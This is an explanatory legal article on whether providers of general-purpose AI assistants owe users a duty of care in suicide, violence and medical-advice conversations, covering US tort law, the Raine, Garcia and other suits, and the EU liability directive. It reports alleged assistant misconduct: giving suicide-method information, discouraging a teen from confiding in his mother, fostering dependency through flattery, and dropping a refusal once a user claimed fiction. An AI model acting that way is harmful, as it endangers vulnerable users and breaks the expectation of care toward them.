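# The duty of care of general-purpose AI assistants in emergencies and other high-stakes conversations

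## What the question is and the legal terms it needs

General-purpose AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, answer questions and do written work on almost any subject, from homework and office tasks to everyday queries. Some users mention, in the middle of an ordinary request, that they want to die, that they have chest pains or that they plan to hurt someone. Dozens of lawsuits, most of them American, now depend on what the company behind the assistant owed its users, or the people around them, at that moment. The dispute is about a *duty of care*, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable care to avoid harm to a given person.

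A *general-purpose assistant* is an AI system that a company offers for many everyday tasks and does not market for health, therapy or safety. This definition excludes therapy apps and companion apps such as Character.AI, where users talk with invented personalities. Excluding companion apps matters because the best-known ruling so far concerns Character.AI. The *provider* is the company that offers the assistant to the public.

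An *incidental high-stakes situation* is a conversation in which life, health or safety turns out to be at risk, though the provider did not sell the assistant to handle such risks. "Incidental" describes how the danger came up, not how grave it is. The pattern is common in the lawsuits. The law firms behind seven of them say that all seven plaintiffs began by using ChatGPT for general help with things like schoolwork, research and writing (Firstpost, *ChatGPT faces seven US lawsuits for acting as 'suicide coach'*).

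### Three kinds of situation

Sometimes users are a danger to themselves. In CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, a mother alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death.

In other conversations the user is a danger to others. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University has sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI responds that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting.

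Other users wish no harm to anyone but rely on advice that could injure them. A Florida pastor alleges in Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* that ChatGPT's inaccurate medical advice led him to delay care until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. In Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, parents allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering their daughter off the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive.

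One suit can involve two of these kinds of case. Axios' *Judges may shape AI safety before Congress does* (2026) describes a father's suit against Google, which alleges that Gemini encouraged his son to plan a mass-casualty attack and later to take his own life. The kinds are still worth separating because the injured person and the complaint differ. When a user is a danger to himself, the injured person is the provider's customer, and the complaint is often that the assistant did too little. When a user is a danger to others, the victim may never have used the product, and protecting that victim may mean reporting a customer to the police. With harmful advice, the assistant's words are the alleged cause, so the claim doesn't depend on whether silence can be wrongful.

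### The spreadsheet conversation

In a hypothetical case, a man using a general-purpose assistant to build a spreadsheet of his household spending asks why a column will not add up. In the same message, he mentions that he took an overdose of his tablets an hour ago. He does not say whether he meant to.

- Version A: it ignores the remark, corrects the formula and finishes the spreadsheet.
- Version B: it reassures him, wrongly, that the amount he took is harmless and that he can sleep it off.
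- Version C: it gives him an emergency number, then carries on with the formula as if nothing had happened.

Suppose that in every version he calls nobody and suffers a lasting injury, which hospital treatment that evening would have prevented. Suppose too that no employee of the provider reads the exchange as it happens.

Only version C contains a *crisis response*, which is what an assistant does in response to signs of danger, such as giving an emergency number, stopping harmful help or alerting a person. Version C's response is minimal, and providers have built more extensive ones. For example, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts* (Rinkerman, 2026) describes an optional ChatGPT feature that lets an adult name a trusted person, whom OpenAI may notify if its systems and reviewers detect talk of self-harm that signals a serious safety concern. OpenAI began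 rolling out the feature in May 2026.

### Negligence

Negligence is the ordinary legal claim for injury caused by carelessness. The plaintiff has to prove four elements: duty, breach, causation and damage. The standard of proof is "more likely than not", which is far lower than in a criminal trial.

Duty means that the defendant owed this particular plaintiff reasonable care. Judges decide this as a matter of law, so a provider that wins on duty can end a case before it reaches a jury. American courts readily find a duty when the defendant's conduct created a risk of physical harm, but much less readily when the defendant only failed to help someone already in danger. Plaintiffs in those cases look for an exception. A *special relationship* is a tie, such as that between therapist and patient, that creates a duty to protect or control someone. An *undertaking* is starting to help someone,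 which can create a duty to do so with reasonable care. Plaintiffs injured by a user may also claim a *duty to warn others*, which is a duty to alert a threatened person or the police that the user is dangerous.

Breach is a failure to take the care that the duty requires. The jury compares what the company did with what a reasonable company would have done in its place. Version B looks careless by almost any standard, but a competent lawyer could argue either side of version C. Some plaintiffs argue negligence per se, in which breaking a safety statute counts as the breach. Four of the eight ChatGPT suits in an early California motion relied on it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026).

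Causation has a factual part and a legal part. The factual part requires that the injury would not have happened but for the breach. The man in version B would have to show that he would have gone to hospital if the assistant had not reassured him. In versions A and C he would have to show that a better reply would have moved him to call, which is harder because he already knew about the overdose and, in version C, already had the number. The legal part requires a link between the breach and the injury that is close enough for a court to hold the defendant responsible. A *superseding cause*, a later act that breaks the legal link between the defendant's conduct and the harm, defeats the claim, and providers can argue that the user's own decision or a gunman's crime was such an act. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) predicts that the negligence and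 wrongful death claims will probably be decided on causation and depend heavily on the facts of each case.

Damage means actual harm, normally injury or death. Five of the eight suits that The Volokh Conspiracy lists are wrongful death claims, over people aged 16 to 48. A near miss gives no claim, so if the man with the spreadsheet had woken up well the next morning, the provider would not be liable in negligence for version B, however bad the reply. This is one reason some legislators prefer rules that apply before anyone gets hurt.

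### Strict product liability

*Strict product liability* is liability for harm from a defective product without proof of carelessness. The plaintiff still has to prove the defect, causation and damage. Two kinds of defect matter most for assistants. A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's design, shared by every unit, that makes it unreasonably dangerous. *Failure to warn* means not telling users about a risk that the maker knew or should have known about. For both, makers have to consider *foreseeable use*, which is any use they should expect, even if they didn't advertise the product for it.

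Negligence and strict liability can lead to different outcomes when the provider was careful. Suppose it had tested its assistant on remarks about overdoses more thoroughly than any rival, and the assistant still produced version B. In negligence, that testing is a good defence. Under strict liability, it is in principle irrelevant, because the jury judges the assistant and not the company's efforts. In practice the contrast is less sharp, because phrases like "unreasonably dangerous" and "should have known" make reasonableness relevant under strict liability too.

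Strict liability traditionally covers tangible products but not services, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*, and courts have typically treated software as a service. OpenAI says in its court filings that ChatGPT is a service, as Focal News reports in *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). A provider that wins this argument escapes strict liability but can still be liable for negligence, which covers careless services as well as products.

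### What a court decides at each stage

A civil case starts with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out the alleged facts and the legal claims based on them. The defendant can first try to end the case with a *motion to dismiss* in federal court or a *demurrer* in a California state court. In ruling on either one, the judge assumes the alleged facts are true and decides only whether they would support a legal claim.

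A California suit against Uber shows how little that settles. The plaintiffs alleged that the Uber app was a "product". In *Argast vs Uber Technologies Inc*, a tentative trial-court ruling, McLaughlin (2023) accepted the allegation as true for the moment and overruled the demurrer, which let the case continue. The ruling left for later whether the plaintiffs could support the allegation with evidence.

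If a case survives, the two sides enter discovery, in which they exchange documents and question witnesses under oath. The defendant may then ask for summary judgment, which a judge grants if the evidence leaves no real factual dispute for a jury. Otherwise the case goes to trial and a verdict, and the loser may appeal. Published appellate decisions bind lower courts in later cases, but trial court rulings do not. McLaughlin, turning down a request from the defendants in the same case, quoted the rule that a written trial court ruling "has no precedential value".

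The Character.AI ruling came at the earliest of these stages. Megan Garcia sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, over the death of her 14-year-old son. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, of a federal court in Florida, let most of the claims go forward and found that Garcia had adequately alleged the duty element of negligence. Rinkerman notes that such decisions do not determine whether the alleged facts are true or whether the claims will succeed.

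### How many suits there are and how far they have got

In early September 2026, OpenAI faced more than 50 consumer harm and wrongful death lawsuits, including 30 new ones over the Tumbler Ridge school shooting in Canada, according to *OpenAI Is Now Facing Over 50 Consumer Harm and Wrongful Death Lawsuits* (Dupré, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists 13 more complaints from 13 and 14 October, eight from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs. One of the private suits concerns the collection of children's data rather than an injury. The total against OpenAI alone is therefore above 60. By 1 December, 33 suits were proceeding together before one San Francisco judge, according to Focal News.

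In *ai chatbot lawsuits*, Moen (2026) reviewed federal dockets and attorneys general's websites and concluded that, as of 25 October 2026, no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury. No trial verdict seems to have followed by early December. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, from 1 December, describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. In the Florida State University case, the parties were still arguing over OpenAI's motion to dismiss in October, when the widow filed the reply that Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers.

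There appears to be no appellate ruling on a provider's duty either. San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the first twelve California suits. In the petition that led to it, the families' lawyers wrote that the field had "a paucity of appellate authority". Garcia's case might have produced an appellate ruling, but Judge Conway refused in July 2025 to certify an early appeal. The parties later settled, and the plaintiffs dismissed the case for good on 15 October 2026.

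The closest verdict so far concerns social media. In March 2026, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features that harmed young users, SCOCAblog reports. This shows that a jury can find software design negligent, but no jury has yet had to decide whether an AI assistant's reply to a person in danger was negligent.

### Duties without a role

Legal duties usually attach to a person's role or to the purpose for which someone sells a product. A doctor owes patients a doctor's care, a lifeguard has to watch the pool, and a drug maker has to study how its drug affects people with the illness it treats. The role or purpose largely determines who can expect protection, how much skill a court should demand and which dangers the defendant should have planned for. An assistant that fixes a formula in one message and discusses an overdose in the next has no single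 role or purpose that a court can use to decide these questions.

A provider can argue that it sold a tool for writing and calculation, never posed as a clinician, and cannot owe a duty on every subject users raise. A plaintiff can reply that a company selling help with everything should expect users to raise any subject, and that a use can be foreseeable even if the company didn't advertise it. The number of users favours the plaintiff on foreseeability. The families' lawyers cite OpenAI's claim of more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and among that many people even a rare remark comes up constantly.

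The provider's argument is strongest in version A, where the assistant did what the company sold it to do and gave the man no bad advice. It is weak in version B because the assistant gave medical advice, whatever its label was. The plaintiff's argument also has a problem. If an assistant took on the duties of every role it can imitate, its provider would owe a doctor's standard of care in one message and an accountant's in the next, and it is hard to see how a jury would apply those standards.

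Alternatively, the law could tie the obligation to the situation. A *minimum behaviour standard* sets the least an assistant must do in a high-stakes situation, whatever its provider marketed it for. Judges and juries could work towards such a standard through individual negligence cases, or a legislature could enact one.

Any such rule depends on recognising the danger, and Rinkerman says one of the core issues in the litigation is whether providers have a duty to identify likely misuse and badly motivated users. The man with the spreadsheet states the danger outright, so it is easy to recognise, but real conversations can move gradually from harmless topics to dangerous ones. Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon whose father is suing OpenAI, started using ChatGPT in 2023 for schoolwork and photo captions, Focal News reports. The suit alleges that the conversations later turned to Stoic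 philosophy and dark statements about existence, and that in late March 2026 he asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself. He died the next month. A court that found a duty in a case like his would still have to decide at which message the duty began.

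## Applying product liability to an assistant

Strict product liability does not apply to services, so courts usually decide whether the assistant is a product before asking whether it was defective.

### Product or service

To decide whether something is a product, American courts often start from § 19 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998). The Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, and is not binding until a court adopts it. § 19 defines a product as "tangible personal property distributed commercially for use or consumption". Other things, such as electricity, count as products when they are distributed and used in much the same way as tangible goods. Services are not products, even when a company sells them.

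ChatGPT is not tangible, so plaintiffs have to argue that it is similar to a tangible product, and that argument has a fair amount of support. OpenAI offers the same system to hundreds of millions of people, none of whom can inspect it or negotiate over how it works, and no professional tailors it to the individual user. In those respects, subscribing to ChatGPT is more like buying a kettle than hiring an accountant. But unlike a kettle buyer, the user never receives a copy of anything. ChatGPT runs on OpenAI's computers, OpenAI keeps altering it, and the system generates its text for each conversation.

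Older decisions mostly favour the provider. Berbari and Laws, writing for the law firm Maslon, cite a Kentucky federal court that refused to treat video games as products, a New York court that called Amazon's website a provider of services, and a California court that considered Airbnb's app a platform connecting users.

*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the most difficult precedent for plaintiffs. Two mushroom hunters relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide what was safe to eat, and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that strict liability covers a book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges reasoned that charts were technical tools, like a compass, while the mushroom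 guide was more like a book about how to use one. The judges added in passing that software that fails to produce the result it was designed for might also be a product.

In version B of the spreadsheet conversation, the assistant tells a man that his overdose is harmless. That reply resembles the mushroom guide in *Winter*, since both contain false statements about what is safe to swallow. But Putnam published someone else's text, while the provider built the machine that composed the reply, and a machine that gives a wrong answer is arguably closer to a faulty compass. *Winter* is also a federal court's reading of California law, which does not bind California's own courts, where most of the ChatGPT suits are.

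### What the Garcia ruling decided

Plaintiffs reply by citing the ruling in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with Character.AI's chatbots, some of which played *Game of Thrones* characters. She sued that October. The company argued that product liability law does not apply to a service "or to intangible content and ideas" (quoted in slides from George Mason University, 2026).

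Judge Anne Conway partly rejected that argument in May 2025. She reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the app's alleged defects, which included its failure to confirm users' ages. In a passage quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, she treated the app as a product so far as the claims arise from its defects "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". She thus kept the distinction made in *Winter* and placed the app's design on the product side. In the same ruling she declined, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. According to Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, Conway also kept the two founders in the case, and kept Google in because it had allegedly helped to launch and sustain the app while knowing of the harms.

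McWaters and Stubblefield (2026), two lawyers writing on AI and product liability, describe a "switch in mindset from service to product". They may be right, but the ruling is weak support because it came from one trial judge, applying Florida law, on a motion to dismiss. The defendants agreed to settle in January 2026 on unpublished terms, and the dismissal that October ended any chance of an appeal on the product question.

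The distinction between a chatbot's design and its words also applies imperfectly to general-purpose assistants. An age check is easy to separate from what a chatbot tells its user. When an assistant gives a bad answer about an overdose, the alleged defect is much harder to separate from the words, and a plaintiff has to identify a cause of the answer, such as the training or a missing safeguard.

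### The coordinated California cases

OpenAI takes the same position that Character Technologies did. In its San Francisco filings, it calls ChatGPT a "software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

OpenAI supported the petition to join the suits together, while two of the plaintiffs, Matthew Raine and First County Bank, opposed it. The suits make many of the same allegations. In the petition, the lawyers behind seven of them say that ChatGPT's design fosters psychological dependency through flattery, human-like mannerisms, replies that prolong the conversation, and a memory that stores intimate details. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), Zane Shamblin's parents allege that ChatGPT caused their 23-year-old son's mental illness and suicide after OpenAI moved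 the chatbot to a model called GPT-4o. Three other plaintiffs, Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, are suing over harm to themselves.

The coordination order of February 2026 paused all challenges to the complaints until a judge took over the coordinated suits. That judge, Ethan Schulman, does not appear to have ruled on the product question. On 1 December 2026, Focal News still described it as a central legal question in the suits.

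Courts have taken different approaches to whether social media platforms are products. In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial court dismissed a negligent design claim because Facebook was "more akin to a service than a product". That year, the federal judge handling the national litigation over teenagers' social media use considered whether each challenged function resembled a product, and declined to classify whole platforms. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) describes courts as moving towards this second approach, considering whether the alleged defect is the kind of design choice that product law already evaluates, such as a default setting, a safeguard or a warning.

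Judging an assistant function by function is probably the better fit. The company decides in advance on a default memory setting or a rule about when to end a chat, and applies it to everyone, much as a carmaker chooses where to put the fuel tank. This approach would also let a judge keep applying *Winter* to claims that amount to "the answer was wrong". It is somewhat artificial, though, because plaintiffs will describe every bad answer as a bad feature.

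A federal court might be the first to decide whether an AI assistant is a product. In *Lyons v. OpenAI*, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg claims that ChatGPT contributed to his suicide, while a state case concerns his killing of his mother, Suzanne Adams. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that on 13 April Judge Seeborg let the federal suit, which includes a strict liability claim, go ahead. His court is in the Ninth Circuit, so *Winter* carries more weight there than before Schulman. Congress could also decide the question through the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would define AI systems as products.

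OpenAI could still face liability if ChatGPT is treated as a service, because calling it a service invites comparison with the humans who provide similar ones. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* describes *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*, filed in March 2026, in which an insurer treats OpenAI as a service provider with a professional's liability and accuses ChatGPT of practising law without a licence.

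### Two tests for a design defect

If the assistant is a product, the plaintiff has to show what was wrong with it. California's tests for design defects come from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on sloping ground when the load shifted. He jumped off, and falling lumber hit him. He argued that the loader should have had outriggers, the arms that steady a machine on a slope. The California Supreme Court held that a plaintiff can prove a design defect in either of two ways.

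Under the *consumer-expectations test*, a design is defective if the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. The plaintiff needn't propose a better design. But in *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), the same court limited the test to cases where ordinary users know from everyday experience how safe the product should be. Drivers know that a car should not explode at a red light, for example, but few know how a wheel assembly should behave in a particular collision. The jury has to use the other test to decide whether the wheel assembly's design was defective.

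Under the *risk-utility test*, the plaintiff has to show that the design caused the injury, and the maker then has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what harm it would have done to the product and its users.

The Restatement requires more of the plaintiff. To show a design defect under § 2(b), the plaintiff must prove that a *reasonable alternative design* would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. Many states follow this rule or a similar one, though Florida's Supreme Court refused in 2015 to make it the only test.

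The man with the spreadsheet would do quite well under the consumer expectations test in version B, where the assistant calls a dangerous overdose harmless. An ordinary person would not expect that from a mass-market assistant, and he would not need an expert to establish this. In version A, where the assistant ignores his remark about tablets, the provider can argue that people have no settled expectations about how a spreadsheet helper responds to such an aside. That argument gets weaker each year as people grow used to chatbots that offer crisis lines.

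Both tests are difficult to apply to language models because an assistant may answer the same message well one time and badly the next. Plaintiffs get around this by challenging the model's training, standing instructions and surrounding safeguards, which stay the same across conversations.

### The Raine complaint under the risk-utility test

The Raine suit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, has the most detailed design allegations on the public record. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, filed by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, 16-year-old Californian Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024 for geometry, chemistry and Spanish grammar. By late autumn he was telling it that he felt no happiness. His parents allege that it gave him technical information about suicide methods from January 2025, discouraged him from confiding in his mother and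 offered to help him write a note. He died on 11 April 2025. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused his death and says the chatbot directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025).

The Raines object to GPT-4o's design, including its show of empathy, its habit of agreeing with the user, and its memory, which OpenAI switched on by default. They emphasize a change in OpenAI's rules most. OpenAI's 2022 guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse self-harm content. The Model Spec, which replaced them in May 2024, instructed it to give users room to feel heard and said it "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

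The 2022 rule, as quoted by the family's lawyers, covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. That is narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the lawyers describe, and it would not obviously include a boy saying that he wanted to die. The later rulebooks also instructed ChatGPT to offer crisis resources, and the 2025 version prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. OpenAI can therefore argue that it never designed ChatGPT to behave as alleged. This defense is weaker than it sounds under strict liability, because the jury judges the product that reached the user, not the company's instructions to it.

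The Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that the family wants an alternative design in which ChatGPT automatically ends conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, along with age verification and parental controls. The complaint also cites a milder option. In September 2025, a group of clinicians recommended that ChatGPT respond to any suicidal thought by immediately stating that it is not human and directing the user to a trusted person or to 988, the American crisis line.

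The gravity of the harm is plain. For its likelihood, the Raines rely on OpenAI's own tests. GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on self-harm instructions when testers sent it single prompts, but 73.5 per cent when OpenAI later tested it on whole dialogues. The drop suggests that the first test did not reflect how people use the product. It doesn't show how often real conversations go wrong, because test dialogues aren't a random sample of them.

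*Feasibility.* National Law Review notes that nobody programs a language model's individual sentences, and quotes Dario Amodei, the head of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, saying that developers do not know at a precise level why a model chooses certain words. That makes it hard to specify a model that would never have written a given reply. This problem matters less for a hard stop, which can be built outside the model. Edelson PC points out that ChatGPT already refuses to reproduce copyrighted books and blocks some images.

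The complaint alleges that OpenAI's systems also scored Adam's messages for risk as he sent them, flagging 377 for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. On those figures, a system set to stop him only above 90 per cent confidence would have done so 23 times. The detector picked up the pattern over months but gave a score of zero to the last photograph he uploaded, which the complaint presents as the clearest sign of danger.

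Changes OpenAI made afterwards, such as the parental controls it announced within weeks of the suit, may also help the family. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the California Supreme Court allowed plaintiffs in strict liability cases to show juries what a maker changed after the injury, which they generally cannot do to prove negligence. Federal court rules mostly exclude such evidence.

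*Effect on other users.* OpenAI has the most to say on this factor. If each of 700 million weekly users sent one message a week, and a filter wrongly stopped one message in 10,000, it would cut off 70,000 people every week. Nurses, students, novelists and the recently bereaved all have reason to discuss suicide. Altman wrote in an October 2025 post that restrictions on mental health topics had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable to many users who had no mental health problems". The post also weakens OpenAI's argument, because it shows that the company accepted this drawback for a while and still ran a popular product.

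An automatic stop could also hurt the people it is meant to protect. Someone who admits to wanting to die and then finds the conversation closed may take it as one more rejection. A crisis counsellor would hesitate to hang up, although the Raines' lawyers treat the instruction not to quit the conversation as a way to keep users engaged.

The family's strongest alternative design is therefore probably narrower than the automatic ending they ask for. ChatGPT would refuse to give information about methods for as long as the danger lasts, provide a crisis number and keep talking about everything else. The refusal needs to last because the complaint describes ChatGPT dropping one once Adam said the information was for fiction. Novelists would lose some technical detail, but not much else would change for anyone. In California, OpenAI would have to persuade a jury that omitting even these limited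 safeguards was worth the risk, which looks difficult on the facts as alleged. It would have a much better chance of defending the lack of a rule that ends every conversation in which suicide comes up.

### Failure to warn

A well-designed product can still be defective if the maker didn't warn of a danger. In California, the plaintiff must show that the risk was known, or knowable from the best scientific knowledge available when the maker sold the product. Makers don't have to warn of dangers that are obvious to everyone.

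The Raines have an unusually direct document on what OpenAI knew. On 26 August 2025, the day they sued, OpenAI wrote in a post that its safeguards worked best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. It said it had learned this "over time". Adam had died four months earlier, so the dispute will be about when OpenAI learned it, and internal test results and emails will matter more than the post. If OpenAI didn't know by April 2025, the family can still argue that it would have found the problem by testing long conversations.

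When the user is a child, the company may have had to warn the parents too. Warnings normally go to the user, but the Restatement's commentary extends the duty to other people whom a reasonable seller should know are in a position to reduce the risk, and parents fit that description well. Charbel Habib, whose son Mathias died in April 2026, told reporters that the family had felt their son was "totally safe" with ChatGPT. According to Focal News, he also said that Mathias would have stayed away from ChatGPT if he had known it was risky. The plaintiff in a warning claim needs this kind of evidence to show that a warning would have changed what somebody did.

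Providers display general disclaimers. For years OpenAI has told users, in a line beneath ChatGPT's text box, that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. A court is unlikely to accept this as a warning about the risks to suicidal users, because an adequate warning has to convey the nature of the danger. Someone reading that line would think of wrong dates and bad arithmetic. They would not learn from it that safeguards may weaken over a long conversation or that a lonely teenager might come to depend on the assistant. The disclaimer has slightly more force in version B of the spreadsheet conversation, where the reply was the sort of factual mistake it mentions. Even then, it appears in small print, long before the emergency, to a man who thinks he is fixing a formula.

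According to the Restatement's commentary, a warning does not make up for an unsafe design if the maker could have provided a reasonably safe one, because people overlook or forget warnings. The same reasoning applies to an assistant, since a person in crisis is unlikely to read a notice carefully.

### Why marketing does not settle the matter

OpenAI sold ChatGPT to Adam Raine as an aid for everyday tasks, and he began by using it as one. Under *Barker*, a maker's liability extends to any use it should reasonably have foreseen. Kitchen-chair makers, for example, know that people stand on chairs to change light bulbs. The rule matters here because the case would nearly end if liability covered only the advertised purpose.

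Providers will struggle to deny that they foresaw conversations about suicide. OpenAI had written rules for them by 2022, and it acknowledged in its February 2025 rulebook that the assistant might cause harm by following a user's instructions. In a September 2025 interview, its chief executive, Sam Altman, estimated that about 1,500 people a week probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and then died by suicide. He was not saying that ChatGPT caused those deaths, but his estimate shows that OpenAI expects the subject to come up. OpenAI also argues that Adam misused the product, which is a defence that arises after the plaintiff has shown a defect.

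Marketing still matters under the consumer-expectations test. Presenting an assistant as a wise companion or advertising its medical knowledge raises what an ordinary user expects, while stating plainly that it is a writing tool lowers those expectations a little. How the assistant behaves probably matters more than how it is marketed. If it tells a user "I'm here for you", a jury may well give that more weight than the terms of service.

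### The European Union's directive

The EU's Directive 2024/2853 replaces its 1985 product liability rules and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software. According to the preamble, this covers AI systems, whether the user installs the software or reaches it through the cloud. The argument that OpenAI is making in San Francisco would therefore fail under the directive.

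European law also has a counterpart to *Winter*. According to the preamble, information is not a product, so the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. The EU's Court of Justice reached a similar result in 2021 in *Krone*, where a newspaper's health tip mistakenly recommended applying grated horseradish for hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed it suffered a skin reaction. The court held that the wrong advice alone did not make the newspaper defective. An assistant's reply is information produced by software, and European courts will have to decide whether product liability covers it. A claimant's best course is to allege, as Garcia did, that the system is defective, rather than base the claim on the content of a particular reply.

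The test for a defect is closer to the consumer-expectations test than to § 2(b). A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider how the maker presented the product, its reasonably foreseeable use, and any ability it has to keep learning after release. The claimant does not have to prove an alternative design, though a judge deciding what safety people may expect will naturally look at what was possible.

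The directive covers "medically recognised damage to psychological health". A European user with a diagnosed psychotic illness could therefore claim without having been physically hurt, but distress that no doctor would diagnose does not qualify. The law is less clear in most American states, where courts are reluctant to compensate mental injury that comes without a physical one.

The largest practical difference is in proof. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The same presumption applies if the product violated mandatory safety rules meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction in foreseeable use caused the harm. A court can also presume defect, causation or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and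 the claimant has shown that the defect or the causal link is likely. The company may rebut any of these presumptions. Version B might count as an obvious malfunction, but Version A probably would not, because the assistant did the task it was given.

Providers cannot contract out of the directive through their terms of use. They also remain responsible for defects that arise from updates, or from a failure to supply safety updates, while the software is under their control. For an assistant like ChatGPT, that is more or less its whole life. Under the preamble, a substantially modified product counts as newly placed on the market when the modification is made. Replacing an assistant's model after 9 December may well bring the assistant under the new rules, even if it launched years ago.

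The directive sets out what national law must achieve, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to pass laws that do so. Germany's justice ministry published its draft in September 2025. If a state misses the deadline, a claimant cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The court would have to apply existing national law, reading it in line with the directive as far as the wording allows. That law is based on the 1985 rules, under which it was never settled whether software is a product.

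## Deciding whether a user in danger is owed help

A family that can't persuade a judge that ChatGPT is a product can still sue OpenAI for negligence in how the company ran the service, but must show that OpenAI owed the user a duty of care. This is harder when the complaint is that the assistant did too little, because American law has long held that there is generally no duty to help someone in danger.

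### The no-rescue rule

Under the common law, the rules that judges have built up case by case, a person who sees a stranger in danger need not help. Section 314 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* (1965) provides that realising someone needs your help does not by itself oblige you to give it. *There's No Such Thing as Affirmative Duty* (Abraham and Kendrick, 2019) gives the example of a pedestrian who steps in front of a car. The driver must take reasonable care to brake, while a bystander on the corner has no duty to do anything. Lawyers would call the driver's careless failure to brake *misfeasance*, meaning harmful conduct, and the bystander's inaction *nonfeasance*, meaning a mere failure to help.

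The standard illustration is *Yania v. Bigan* (1959). Joseph Yania visited John Bigan's strip mine in Pennsylvania on business, jumped into a trench holding eight to ten feet of water, and drowned. His widow alleged that Bigan had taunted him into jumping and then left him there. The state's Supreme Court rejected both complaints. It held that Bigan was not liable for taunting an adult in full possession of his faculties into jumping, though it thought the answer might differ for a child or a mentally impaired person. It also said that Bigan had a moral duty to attempt a rescue but no legal one, unless he was legally responsible for putting Yania in danger.

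The part about rescue helps OpenAI more than the part about taunting, because several of the users in the lawsuits were children or, according to the complaints, had lost touch with reality.

The *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm* (2012) rewrites the rule in terms of risk. Under § 37, people owe no duty of care over a risk that their conduct did not create, unless one of the exceptions in §§ 38 to 44 applies. In *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties*, Schwartz and Appel (2011), who are defence lawyers, go through a draft of those exceptions one by one and think some go too far.

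### Creating the risk

Under § 39, a defendant who created a danger, unlike a bystander, has a duty to protect others from it, even if he was careful at the time. For example, a driver whose car stalls in the road through no fault of his own must still protect oncoming traffic from it.

Plaintiffs therefore have good reason to plead that the conversation itself created the danger. Tech Justice Law (2026), which helped file the suit over Mathias Habib's death, described him in its announcement as a boy with no history of mental health problems whom ChatGPT led, unprompted, into conversations about life as suffering and death as freedom. If a jury believed that, OpenAI would be in the driver's position.

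The *Garcia* ruling also fits here. Florida's courts have held since *McCain v. Florida Power* (1992) that a person whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people inside it. In one of the messages that Judge Conway set out and Rinkerman reproduces, a chatbot character asked the boy, shortly before he shot himself, to come home to it. The ruling would help a plaintiff much less if their relative had only told a chatbot about a danger that already existed.

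A related exception covers people who stop others from helping. Abraham and Kendrick cite railways that blocked fire engines and *Soldano v. O'Daniels* (1983), a California case in which a restaurant refused to let someone telephone the police. The Raines' allegation that ChatGPT discouraged Adam from confiding in his mother is similar if talking a person out of seeking help counts as stopping others from giving it.

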